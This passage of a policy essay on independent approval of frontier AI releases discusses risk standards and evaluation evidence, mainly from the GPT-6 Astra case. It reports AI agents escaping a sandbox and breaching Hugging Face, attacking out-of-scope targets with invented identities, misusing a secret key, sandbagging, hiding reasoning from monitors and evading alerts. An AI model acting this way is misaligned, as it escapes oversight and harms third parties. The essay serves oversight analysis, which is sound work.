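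| Consent | They chose to buy shares under known rules | They never agreed to the risk |
| Exit | They can usually sell before a deal, but a buyout binds everyone | They can't avoid a pandemic or a failed power grid |
| Vote | They vote on some deals | They have no vote in the company |
| Standing to sue | They can sue over directors' breaches of duty | They can usually sue only over their own injuries |
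| Loss | Mostly money, at a price per share | Death, illness and damage that is hard to value |
| Compensation | The controller can often pay the difference | The harm may exceed everything the company owns |
| Reversibility | A court can block a deal or award money | Deaths and copied model weights can't be undone |

Third parties are also less likely to agree with one another than minority shareholders are. Every minority shareholder in the buyout would prefer $90 to $80, so a committee can bargain for all of them. Among third parties, a patient who could benefit from faster drug research and a neighbour who fears a new pathogen may reasonably disagree about releasing a model, even though both face the same general danger.

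These differences have exceptions. Some third parties, such as hospitals whose software a model can attack, are easy to identify and could take part in a review. And minority shareholders who hold their shares through a pension fund may know nothing about the deal. But the fund has legal authority to vote on their behalf, while nobody at an AI company has similar authority from the public.

#### Why approval can't bind strangers

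A majority vote can bind a minority shareholder who voted no, because everyone who buys shares accepts that votes may go against them. A special committee has authority for a similar reason, since it consists of directors, who can act for the shareholders under the company's rules. Delaware's approval rules can therefore protect a deal from later claims without each shareholder's separate consent.

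A safety committee has no authority to accept risks on behalf of strangers. Suppose an AI company appoints excellent, fully independent scientists, who study a model for months and approve its release. If the model then helps someone poison a city's water, the company can't claim that the committee accepted the risk for the victims. It can only use the approval as evidence that it took reasonable care.

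A vote by the company's users wouldn't solve the problem either. Users benefit from the model and can stop using it, but they have no more right than the company to accept a risk on their neighbours' behalf.

### What approval for third parties would need

Nobody can collect consent from every person at risk, so an approver's mandate to act for those people would have to come from a law or from a charter that a public official can enforce. Independence from the developer isn't enough, because a retired judge with no shares in the company could still decide that the job was to protect its investors. OpenAI's mission rule comes closest to a suitable mandate, although its intended beneficiary is humanity as a whole rather than the particular people a release puts at risk.

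The approver would also need a standard of acceptable risk, fixed before the developer asks for approval. A shareholder can accept $80 for any reason, such as needing cash quickly, but an approver acting for strangers can't rely on personal preference in the same way.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace and industrial safety, offers a possible starting point. In its guidance, it treats 1 in 10,000 as the highest yearly chance of death that an industrial activity should impose on any member of the public, and about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

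That limit alone would not be enough for frontier AI. Suppose the $500 billion of harm in the example represents 50,000 deaths within a year, at $10 million each. With a 1% chance of disaster spread evenly over 8 billion people, each person's risk of death would be about 1 in 16 million, well within the limit. But the same British guidance also treats a chance of more than 1 in 5,000 a year as intolerable for an industrial accident that could kill 50 or more people. The release's 1% chance of disaster would be 50 times that threshold, and the disaster could kill 1,000 times as many people.

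This strict limit could block a release that the earlier calculation favours. A society may still prefer the limit, because one disaster that kills 50,000 people can do more damage than the same number of scattered deaths. A legislature should make that choice openly rather than leave it to each approver.

Shareholders receive information before they vote, but the approver can't send a document to every person at risk, so it would have to publish its reasons instead. It can state which dangers it considered, which standard it applied, what evidence it relied on and whether any member disagreed, while leaving out details that would help an attacker. Courts, legislators and outside experts could then notice if it had ignored a serious danger or begun to apply a weaker standard.

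Finally, victims should ketheir right to claim damages even after a release is approved. Company law sometimes preserves a remedy after approval too. A Delaware shareholder who votes against a cash buyout can usually ask a court to appraise the shares and order payment of their fair value, even if the approval was sound. Third parties have a stronger case for keeping their claims because they had no vote.

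In American law, regulatory approval blocks some injury claims over medical products but not others. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a drug's label didn't bar a claim by a musician who had lost her arm after an injection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal law barred most similar claims over medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. An early version of California's SB 813, a bill on outside review of AI, would have given approved developers a defence against some injury claims.

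Developers can reasonably argue for such protection, since they may see little point in a demanding approval process that leaves them just as exposed to lawsuits. But full protection would be dangerous when the approver depends on evidence from the developer, because a company could gain approval by hiding a bad result and then use that approval to block lawsuits. Courts could instead treat approval as evidence of reasonable care, and ignore it if the company had withheld something important.

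### Whether courts, insurers or governments would do better

Some critics would drop the approver for third parties. In a tort case, nobody has to guess what a large group of strangers would want, because each victim can hire a lawyer, describe the actual injury and demand payment for it. An approver might also become too friendly with developers, and its approval might weaken the tort claims that now protect the public.

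That is a good reason to preserve those claims, but relying on them has limits. In the example, the company could pay for only a fifth of the harm, and the dead can't benefit from damages. Tort law also gives a careful developer little guidance before release if the courts have never decided a similar case.

Compulsory insurance could fix part of this. An insurer that covered all $500 billion would charge at least $5 billion for a 1% risk, so the company would pay for the full expected harm before release. It would then buy the $1 billion safeguard, because that would cut the premium by about $2.5 billion. Unlike most proposed approvers, the insurer would also have its own money at stake.

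Full insurance can also prevent releases that would be beneficial overall. Without the safeguard, the company would earn $2 billion but pay $5 billion for insurance, so it would cancel a release with a net benefit of $1 billion to everyone combined. To go ahead, it would have to raise prices enough to collect at least $3 billion of the users' $4 billion benefit. Developers of widely useful models may not be able to do that, especially if rivals offer something similar for less.

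The larger problem is that no insurer sells a $500 billion policy. The nuclear industry has partly solved this by sharing losses. Each American operator carries about $500 million of insurance for a site, and the whole industry shares larger losses up to a total of roughly $16 billion, which is about where the law limits the operators' liability. Frontier developers could form a similar pool, which would pay victims more reliably than one bankrupt company. But nuclear operators also need a licence, because even a large pool can't pay for the worst accidents.

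Elected governments have the best claim to speak for people who never dealt with the company. A legislature can weigh jobs, medicine and national security along with the danger of an accident, while a private expert has no right to make those trade-offs for everyone.

That argument is strong on who should set the standard, but it doesn't require officials to examine every model themselves. A legislature could decide how much risk is acceptable and authorise a specialist body to apply that limit. The specialists would have a public mandate, and courts could check whether they had followed it. People in other countries would still be unable to vote for the legislature that set the limit, even though a model released in California can harm them.

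## What an approver can check before release

A specialist body that applies a legal limit on risk has to decide whether a particular model stays within it. Nobody can test "safe enough to release" directly, so an approver would have to break it into claims that evidence can support or refute:

1. The developer knows what dangerous things the model can do.
2. The safeguards stop people from misusing it.
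3. The model stays within its authority, meaning that it takes no actions that its users or developer haven't allowed.
4. The weights are secure against theft.
5. Monitoring catches harmful behaviour soon enough to stop it.
6. The developer followed its promised process and tested the same model that it plans to release.

The claims can partly make up for one another. A model that can't help an attacker needs little protection against misuse, while a very capable one may be acceptable if its safeguards are strong.

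GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because OpenAI published a great deal of evidence about it. The safeguards part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) publicly summarizes an internal report that OpenAI's leadership used when approving the release. An outside approver would also need the internal report, since the summary leaves out details that could help attackers.

### Dangerous abilities

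It is easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. OpenAI had good evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber abilities. In one test, staff told Astra to break into a widely used web browser and gave it no technical advice. Astra broke into a version that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

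Standard benchmarks were less informative. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But in one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

Outside testers had more mixed results. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

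In December, three months after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more worrying result. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

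Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives three reasons for caution about the results: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. But AISI treats the results as a minimum because larger budgets or human help could have improved them. An approver who examined Astra in September could not have had this evidence.

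Test results also depend on how refusals are scored. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly in a test of practical knowledge about making biological weapons, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%.

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a test of weapons-related knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that hid abilities on its own. Astra was following instructions, so these results aren't evidence that it does this unprompted.

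Government institutes and specialist organisations can repeat most of these tests if they have enough time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio got four business days with Astra before its release. The voluntary standard SecureBio follows states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

### Safeguards against misuse

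OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with a fixed set of prompts. Astra refused 91.5% of those about cyberattacks (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The test conditions could make Astra look weaker or stronger than it is. OpenAI tested the model without the filters that protect the public product, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But OpenAI's attacking systems had written the prompts to defeat its earlier models, which put Sol at a disadvantage. Half of the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, so Astra hadn't simply memorised that system's methods.

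Attackers can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 83% of the time:

1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 0.83

The real figure could be much lower, because the filters would stop some attempts, or higher, because attackers learn from their failures.

OpenAI also hired four private organisations to attack the model with its safeguards on, and let them see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI, which could also read Astra's reasoning, found new jailbreaks in its own searches and added protections against them.

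An approver can check how hard a model's safeguards are to break, but should not expect proof that they are unbreakable. By December 2025, AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its experts needed to find a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of request had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. A developer could therefore claim, for example, that a skilled team failed to break the safeguards in 200 hours, and an approver could hire another team to check this.

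### Staying within authority

OpenAI designed a test of this claim after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test those agents had been working on, and placed decoys in the surrounding computer systems. A model could get the answer by breaking into a decoy, but it wasn't authorised to do that as part of its task.

OpenAI announced two days before Astra's release that GPT-5.6 Sol had attacked the decoys in 56% of runs (the system card gives 55.4%). Astra never attacked them. OpenAI ran both models without their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show how either behaves in normal use.

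AISI also tested Astra before its release, but published its full findings on 28 September. It gave the model difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

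The targets were outside the task's scope, and Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and no real systems were involved.

#### Why both results can be true

A failure rate measures how a model behaves in a particular test, and the two tests gave Astra different targets to attack. OpenAI's decoys were close to the assigned task, and attacking them was an obvious form of cheating, which OpenAI had penalised on other tasks during training. In AISI's simulation, Astra could attack software that apparently belonged to strangers, which may have looked less like the cheating it had learned to avoid.

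Instructions also made a large difference to how often Astra attacked. In the AISI results in OpenAI's system card, it attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the task didn't mention internet access, but in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions ruled out access more clearly. It isn't clear why AISI's later figure of 29.2% is so much higher than 12%.

Sol did far worse than Astra in OpenAI's test, but Astra did worse in AISI's, completing attacks more than four times as often as Sol. One possible reason is that a supply-chain attack takes many steps, so a more capable model finishes more of the attacks it starts.

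An approver could accept that Astra left the decoys alone, but not that it generally stays within its authority. OpenAI's own card warns against the second conclusion.

Neither test measures how often Astra oversteps in ordinary work. OpenAI came closer to measuring this by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tool responses. Its monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. The lower count for Astra is good evidence of improvement, but only for coding work like that of OpenAI's staff.

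### What a clean test proves

Astra's perfect result on the decoys doesn't mean that its true failure rate is zero. Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that fits a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small values of p, this gives

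p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate may therefore still be as high as 1%. If people used the model a million times a day, that would mean 10,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need about three million clean trials.

OpenAI doesn't state the number of runs in its decoy test, but it reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of them, which suggests at least 400 runs. The table applies the rule to that minimum and to two clean results for which OpenAI gives the sample size.

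| Test | Clean trials | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 300-trial example | 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Astra and the decoys, if there were 400 runs | 400 | 0.75% | 7,500 |
| Apollo Research's runs in which the prompt explained the harm of false data | 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| Replayed staff tasks, counting only flags at the highest level of severity | 54,218 | 0.0055% | 55 |

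These are upper limits, and the true rates could be far lower. The last column is also valid only if the trials resemble real use, and those in the decoy test don't. OpenAI chose the hardest tasks it could find, so Astra might behave better in ordinary work.

The rule can also make a test look stronger than it is. Running one task 300 times shows a lot about that task but little about others, so the trials aren't independent. The decoy test used only two planted services, however many times OpenAI ran it. The tester also has to notice every failure, which in the replayed tasks depended on an AI monitor.

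### Models that recognise tests

A clean result is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises half of the 300 trials and always behaves well in those. Only the other 150 show how it would act in real use, so the limit doubles from 1% to 2%. If it recognises all of them, the test shows almost nothing about its behaviour elsewhere.

Astra often recognised tests. Apollo found that at a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

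OpenAI tried to correct for this in the replayed coding tasks by excluding every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The exclusion is a reasonable partial correction, but it can't remove cases in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

A model that recognises a test can also look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and may have attacked because it expected no real harm. That would be only partly reassuring, since models can be wrong about what is real. During AISI's cyber testing from 25 to 28 July, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet 19 times across 122 attempts, according to an AISI paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to persuade the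 maintainer of a real software project to accept its code. AISI couldn't tell how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to get results that apply much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said predictions get worse as testers move from a single model to several interacting agents. AISI can look for kinds of failure that earlier models have shown, but it calls finding entirely new kinds an "urgent and open technical question".

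Mallen still thinks the tests are worth having. He sees strong evidence that current models don't cheat to pursue long-term goals beyond their current task. An approver can use such findings to reject or restrict a model, even when the tests can't prove that a release is safe.

### Security, monitoring and process

**Weight security.** OpenAI lists access controls, encryption, network isolation and monitoring among its protections for Astra's weights, but its security section includes no results from attempts to steal them. An approver could hire specialists or ask an intelligence agency to try, and keep the details secret. The absence of a known theft is weak evidence that the weights are secure, because a competent thief would hide the theft.

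The model may also attack the systems that contain it. In another OpenAI test, Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets modelled on the kind of software used in the company's internal systems, while Sol broke through one. OpenAI has further layers of protection behind this software, which an approver would also need to test.

**Monitoring.** OpenAI's monitors read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works. Astra is better than earlier models at controlling that text. It followed OpenAI's instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack a decoy and merely told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less.

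Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did much better and caught all of those ordered attacks. But in a separate sabotage test, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the alert that calls OpenAI's security team. In public use, monitoring runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor can stop it.

OpenAI accepted this weakness partly because its tests showed that Astra respected restrictions better than Sol. AISI's comparison of the two models undermines that reasoning. An approver should therefore check whether a developer has used one doubtful claim to excuse a weakness in another.

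Outside experts can test monitors if they have access to the model's reasoning and to the monitoring system. AISI measured how well Astra could control its reasoning, but it didn't have time for the planned tests on longer tasks and didn't test whether Astra could evade monitors.

For an auditor with access to internal records, claims about process are the easiest to check. Outsiders without that access depend on the company's account. For example, when AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

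The approver also needs a final version of the evidence. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of how little its alignment tests could prove. Later that month, it corrected some health scores because of a setup error. Someone approving the release on 3 September would have read the shorter discussion and the uncorrected scores.

### How harm came before release

An approver who had examined only finished products would not have seen the main model behind the Hugging Face breach, an internal research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, but the prototype carried out much of the activity.

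The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. They could download software packages through Artifactory, a storage service that OpenAI ran inside its research systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how they turned it into a way out:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed |
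| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory; around then, an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised access |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator control of Artifactory |
| 8 July | After OpenAI had fixed the earlier flaws, agents got out through a new one |
| 10–13 July | Agents used exposed login details to get into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production workers (programs that process data) and copied four private code repositories |
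| 19–20 July | OpenAI detected the activity and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI believes its public safeguards would have prevented the breach, but it had switched them off to measure the models' full abilities. An approver would ask for this kind of test, so it has to consider whether the tests themselves are safe. AISI's July incident shows that a government tester can have the same problem.

Independent review came after the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They could study the attack closely, but their assignment excluded the warning signs in May and June.

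### Approving training, internal use and release

Each decision in a model's life gives an approver different information and a chance to prevent different harms.

| Decision | What the approver can check | What approval could prevent | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Isolation from the internet, monitoring, rules for stopping a run | Escape during an experiment; theft of an unfinished model | Nobody yet knows the model's full abilities |
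| Internal use | Test results, staff access, the model's permissions | Sabotage or accidents inside the company, including damage to later models | The safeguards for public use may not exist yet |
| Release | The exact model and safeguards that users will get | Public misuse and accidents | It comes too late to prevent earlier harm |

A developer may run thousands of experiments, so approving each one separately would halt research. An approver could instead license the computing environment and set conditions for its use, much as governments license laboratories to handle dangerous pathogens. One condition could require the developer to stop a run and notify the approver if an agent gets unauthorised internet access. That condition would have required OpenAI to stop and report in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

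An inspector might still have missed the flaws in Artifactory, which nobody knew about in advance. A rule requiring a response to the first escape doesn't depend on predicting how the escape will happen.

Internal use needs its own approval. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says a model like Astra must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. OpenAI also began with a period of restricted internal use. An outside approver could adopt the same steps but would set its own pass mark.

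#### Changes that should require a new approval

A model can change a great deal after release without getting a new name. A workable rule is that the developer needs new approval for any change that could make one of the six claims false. These changes would usually qualify:

- Further training that could add abilities or weaken refusals.
- New tools, broader permissions or longer periods of work without supervision. On 29 September, OpenAI added "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, to the model's existing system card.
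- Weaker safeguards or access for a new group of users. With the settings for OpenAI's vetted security users, Astra completed 92% of requests to create demonstration attacks, compared with 2.4% under the standard settings.
- Release of the weights.
- Serious new evidence, even if the model hasn't changed. AISI's findings of September and December are both examples.

Approval should cover the whole configuration, because a model that refuses nearly all requests of one kind under its public settings can fulfil most of them under the settings for security users. Those settings are useful for defence, and an approver might well allow them for vetted users, but approval of the public version shouldn't automatically include them.

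Developers should be able to tighten a filter or withdraw a feature immediately and notify the approver afterwards. Otherwise, they might leave a known danger in place while waiting for permission to fix it. Small changes to price or appearance wouldn't need approval. A large price cut might need it, because users could afford more computing for their agents, and AISI has found that agents can do more with a bigger computing budget.

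### Safety cases as the document to approve

A safety case is a better document for an approver than a system card, which only reports results. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the results justify a particular decision, so the approver can examine each step of the argument and reject any that fails. Because each safety case covers one stated use, the developer would write separate ones for internal use and general release.

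The simplest kind is an inability argument, which is meant to show that a model can't cause the harm in question. In 2024, AISI published a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks. Astra's biology results could support one at the Critical level, because the model passed none of OpenAI's four current tests for that level. But OpenAI set the pass marks itself, with advice from outside experts, and describes them as preliminary.

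Astra's cyber abilities rule out an inability argument there, so the developer has to show that safeguards and good behaviour are enough. Suppose it claims that the model will rarely attack systems outside its task. The case might estimate that the model attempts such an attack in 1 of 10,000 tasks and that monitoring misses 1 in 100 attempts:

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

The result is one undetected attack in a million tasks, but only if attempts and missed detections are independent. A model that tried to attack might also hide its reasoning, in which case monitoring would fail when it was needed. The actual rate would then be far higher than the calculated one, even though the arithmetic was correct. An approver could catch this error because the safety case would have to include the independence assumption explicitly.

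The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it. The developer chooses the claims, the tests and the pass marks, and wants the model to be approved. A safety case can leave out the test that would have mattered most even if every sentence in it is true. Honest developers can also persuade themselves that their model is safe, since they spend weeks looking for reasons why it is.

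OpenAI published unfavourable results about Astra, including the 60 attacks in AISI's early runs and the decline in monitoring. But the card's overview presented Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

It would be better for the developer to write the safety case and for the approver to decide what it must cover. An approver that wrote the case itself would know less about the model than the developer does, and might become attached to its own argument. The approver could set the list of claims and the pass marks before testing begins, require the developer to report the results of every test, and pay a separate team to write the strongest case against release. The approver could then repeat the few tests on which the decision depends.

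With Astra, the separate team would probably have focused on the claim about authority. AISI had tested the model before release and already had results that conflicted with the decoy test. An approver could have asked AISI to test Sol in the same simulation and delayed the decision until the comparison was ready.

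## Whether approvers stay independent and use their power

An approver with all the evidence it needs can still approve a dangerous model because the people who want the release control its income or its members' careers. It can also refuse a release for bad reasons, or use its power so clumsily that it loses that power. Very few AI releases have depended on an independent approver, so much of the evidence on these failures comes from other industries.

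### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. Normally the factory chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a randomised trial to test whether auditors would report more honestly under a different arrangement.

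The trial covered 473 factories and lasted two years. About half of them kept the normal arrangement. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work.
2. A common fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and measured the same pollutants again.
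4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the normal arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, which suggests that the auditors had invented or adjusted them.

The changes made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time were more honest under the new one. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the usual differences between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

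The trial is the clearest evidence that an examiner's honesty depends on who chooses and pays them. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so we can't tell how much random assignment would achieve without the re-checks or the higher fee. The regulator could also close a factory that polluted badly enough, which gave factories a reason to care about an honest report. AI developers may have no such reason if nobody can stop a release.

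Pollution is also easier to recheck than AI risk. A second team can repeat a jailbreak test and compare the results, much as the engineers did with smoke, but it can't measure whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. An approver that was too lenient on that question would therefore be harder to catch.

### Boeing employees who approved for the government

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. It doesn't have enough staff to check every part, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve much of the design on its behalf. Boeing chose and paid the employees who did this for its aircraft.

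In both 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The US House transportation committee's 2020 final report describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, a result the pilot judged "catastrophic". The committee found that four Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA knew about the result, and found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

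The employees may have had reason to keep quiet. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of those who approved designs for the FAA perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities also found signs of such pressure and concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly.

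Approvers who work for the government can also give way to a company, even though it can't dismiss them. FAA specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables against debris from a broken engine, but their managers sided with Boeing.

Congress responded in 2020 with a law that gave the FAA a say in which employees Boeing could choose and banned managers from interfering with them. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the same law found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but hadn't removed them. Managers could still influence the employees' pay and their place in the order of layoffs.

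The inquiries blamed many things besides delegation, including Boeing's failure to share information and its competition with Airbus. The United States had a very good record on airline safety during years of delegated approval. The MAX case shows how delegation can fail, though not how often. An AI regulator that used a developer's safety staff would run the same risk, because those staff would owe a duty to the regulator while their managers at the company decided their pay.

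### Releases that bypassed the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve new models before either company released them. At least one test version reached the public without its approval, when Microsoft tried an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022. Microsoft first denied the test when a former OpenAI employee described it in 2024, then confirmed it and acknowledged that the board had reviewed it only afterwards.

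Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, described the Indian launch at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to Courthouse News, she called it a sign that OpenAI wasn't upholding its safety processes. Her opinion of the company is open to dispute, but the bypass isn't in serious doubt, because Microsoft admitted it.

The evidence about other models is weaker. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in 2025 that Altman told OpenAI's directors the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof, she found that the joint board had approved only one.

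Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described another incident in sworn testimony. She said Altman lied to her when he told her the company's lawyers had decided that a new model didn't need to go through the joint board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Her testimony is evidence that someone tried to avoid a review, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI released the model without one. OpenAI won the trial (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*), but the verdict doesn't necessarily settle whether her account was accurate.

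In these cases, people either didn't ask the board or claimed they didn't need to. The company never overruled a refusal by the board. A required signature is stronger than a veto only if the release can't happen without it. A company could build the requirement into its software, so that engineers can't make a model available to customers until the approver has entered its decision. Someone who doesn't want the launch would also have to decide which releases need approval, which remains unclear for OpenAI's present committee.

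### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside approver depends on employees to tell it about problems. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' written reasoning readable so that humans could monitor it.

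The dispute began with a news story in September about the design of GPT-6 Astra. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had worked on METR's investigation and has since joined METR. OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him.

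Balesni and Korbak say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the story. Balesni says the company had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he first removed company secrets from it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him verbally, with nothing in writing, that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

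Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier. A spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem, but didn't explain what was.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that it had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said that using Signal broke its rules but wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

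The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has good reason to keep its designs secret, and even Anthropic, which gives METR broad access, tells its staff not to share model architectures. But OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't check its account. Korbak reports that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. He is a party to the dispute, but such fear would be natural whether or not the dismissals were justified, since the remaining staff can't tell exactly what the three did wrong.

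The researchers asked OpenAI's board and safety bodies to state clearly how employees may work with outside groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI would have said this whatever it believed, and treats clear rules as an early test of its sincerity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats also asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight exists.

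OpenAI has a written policy against retaliation for raising concerns, but it is hard to rely on when the company gives another reason for a dismissal and no neutral person examines that reason. California's SB 53 doesn't fully close this gap. It protects staff who report dangers to public authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. A law that made these evaluators part of an approval process would need to protect staff who report to them.

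### Who pays the evaluators, and how few they are

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from AI companies and their employees, many of whom own valuable shares in the companies METR examines. It relies on donors instead, and received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings philanthropists together to fund large projects.

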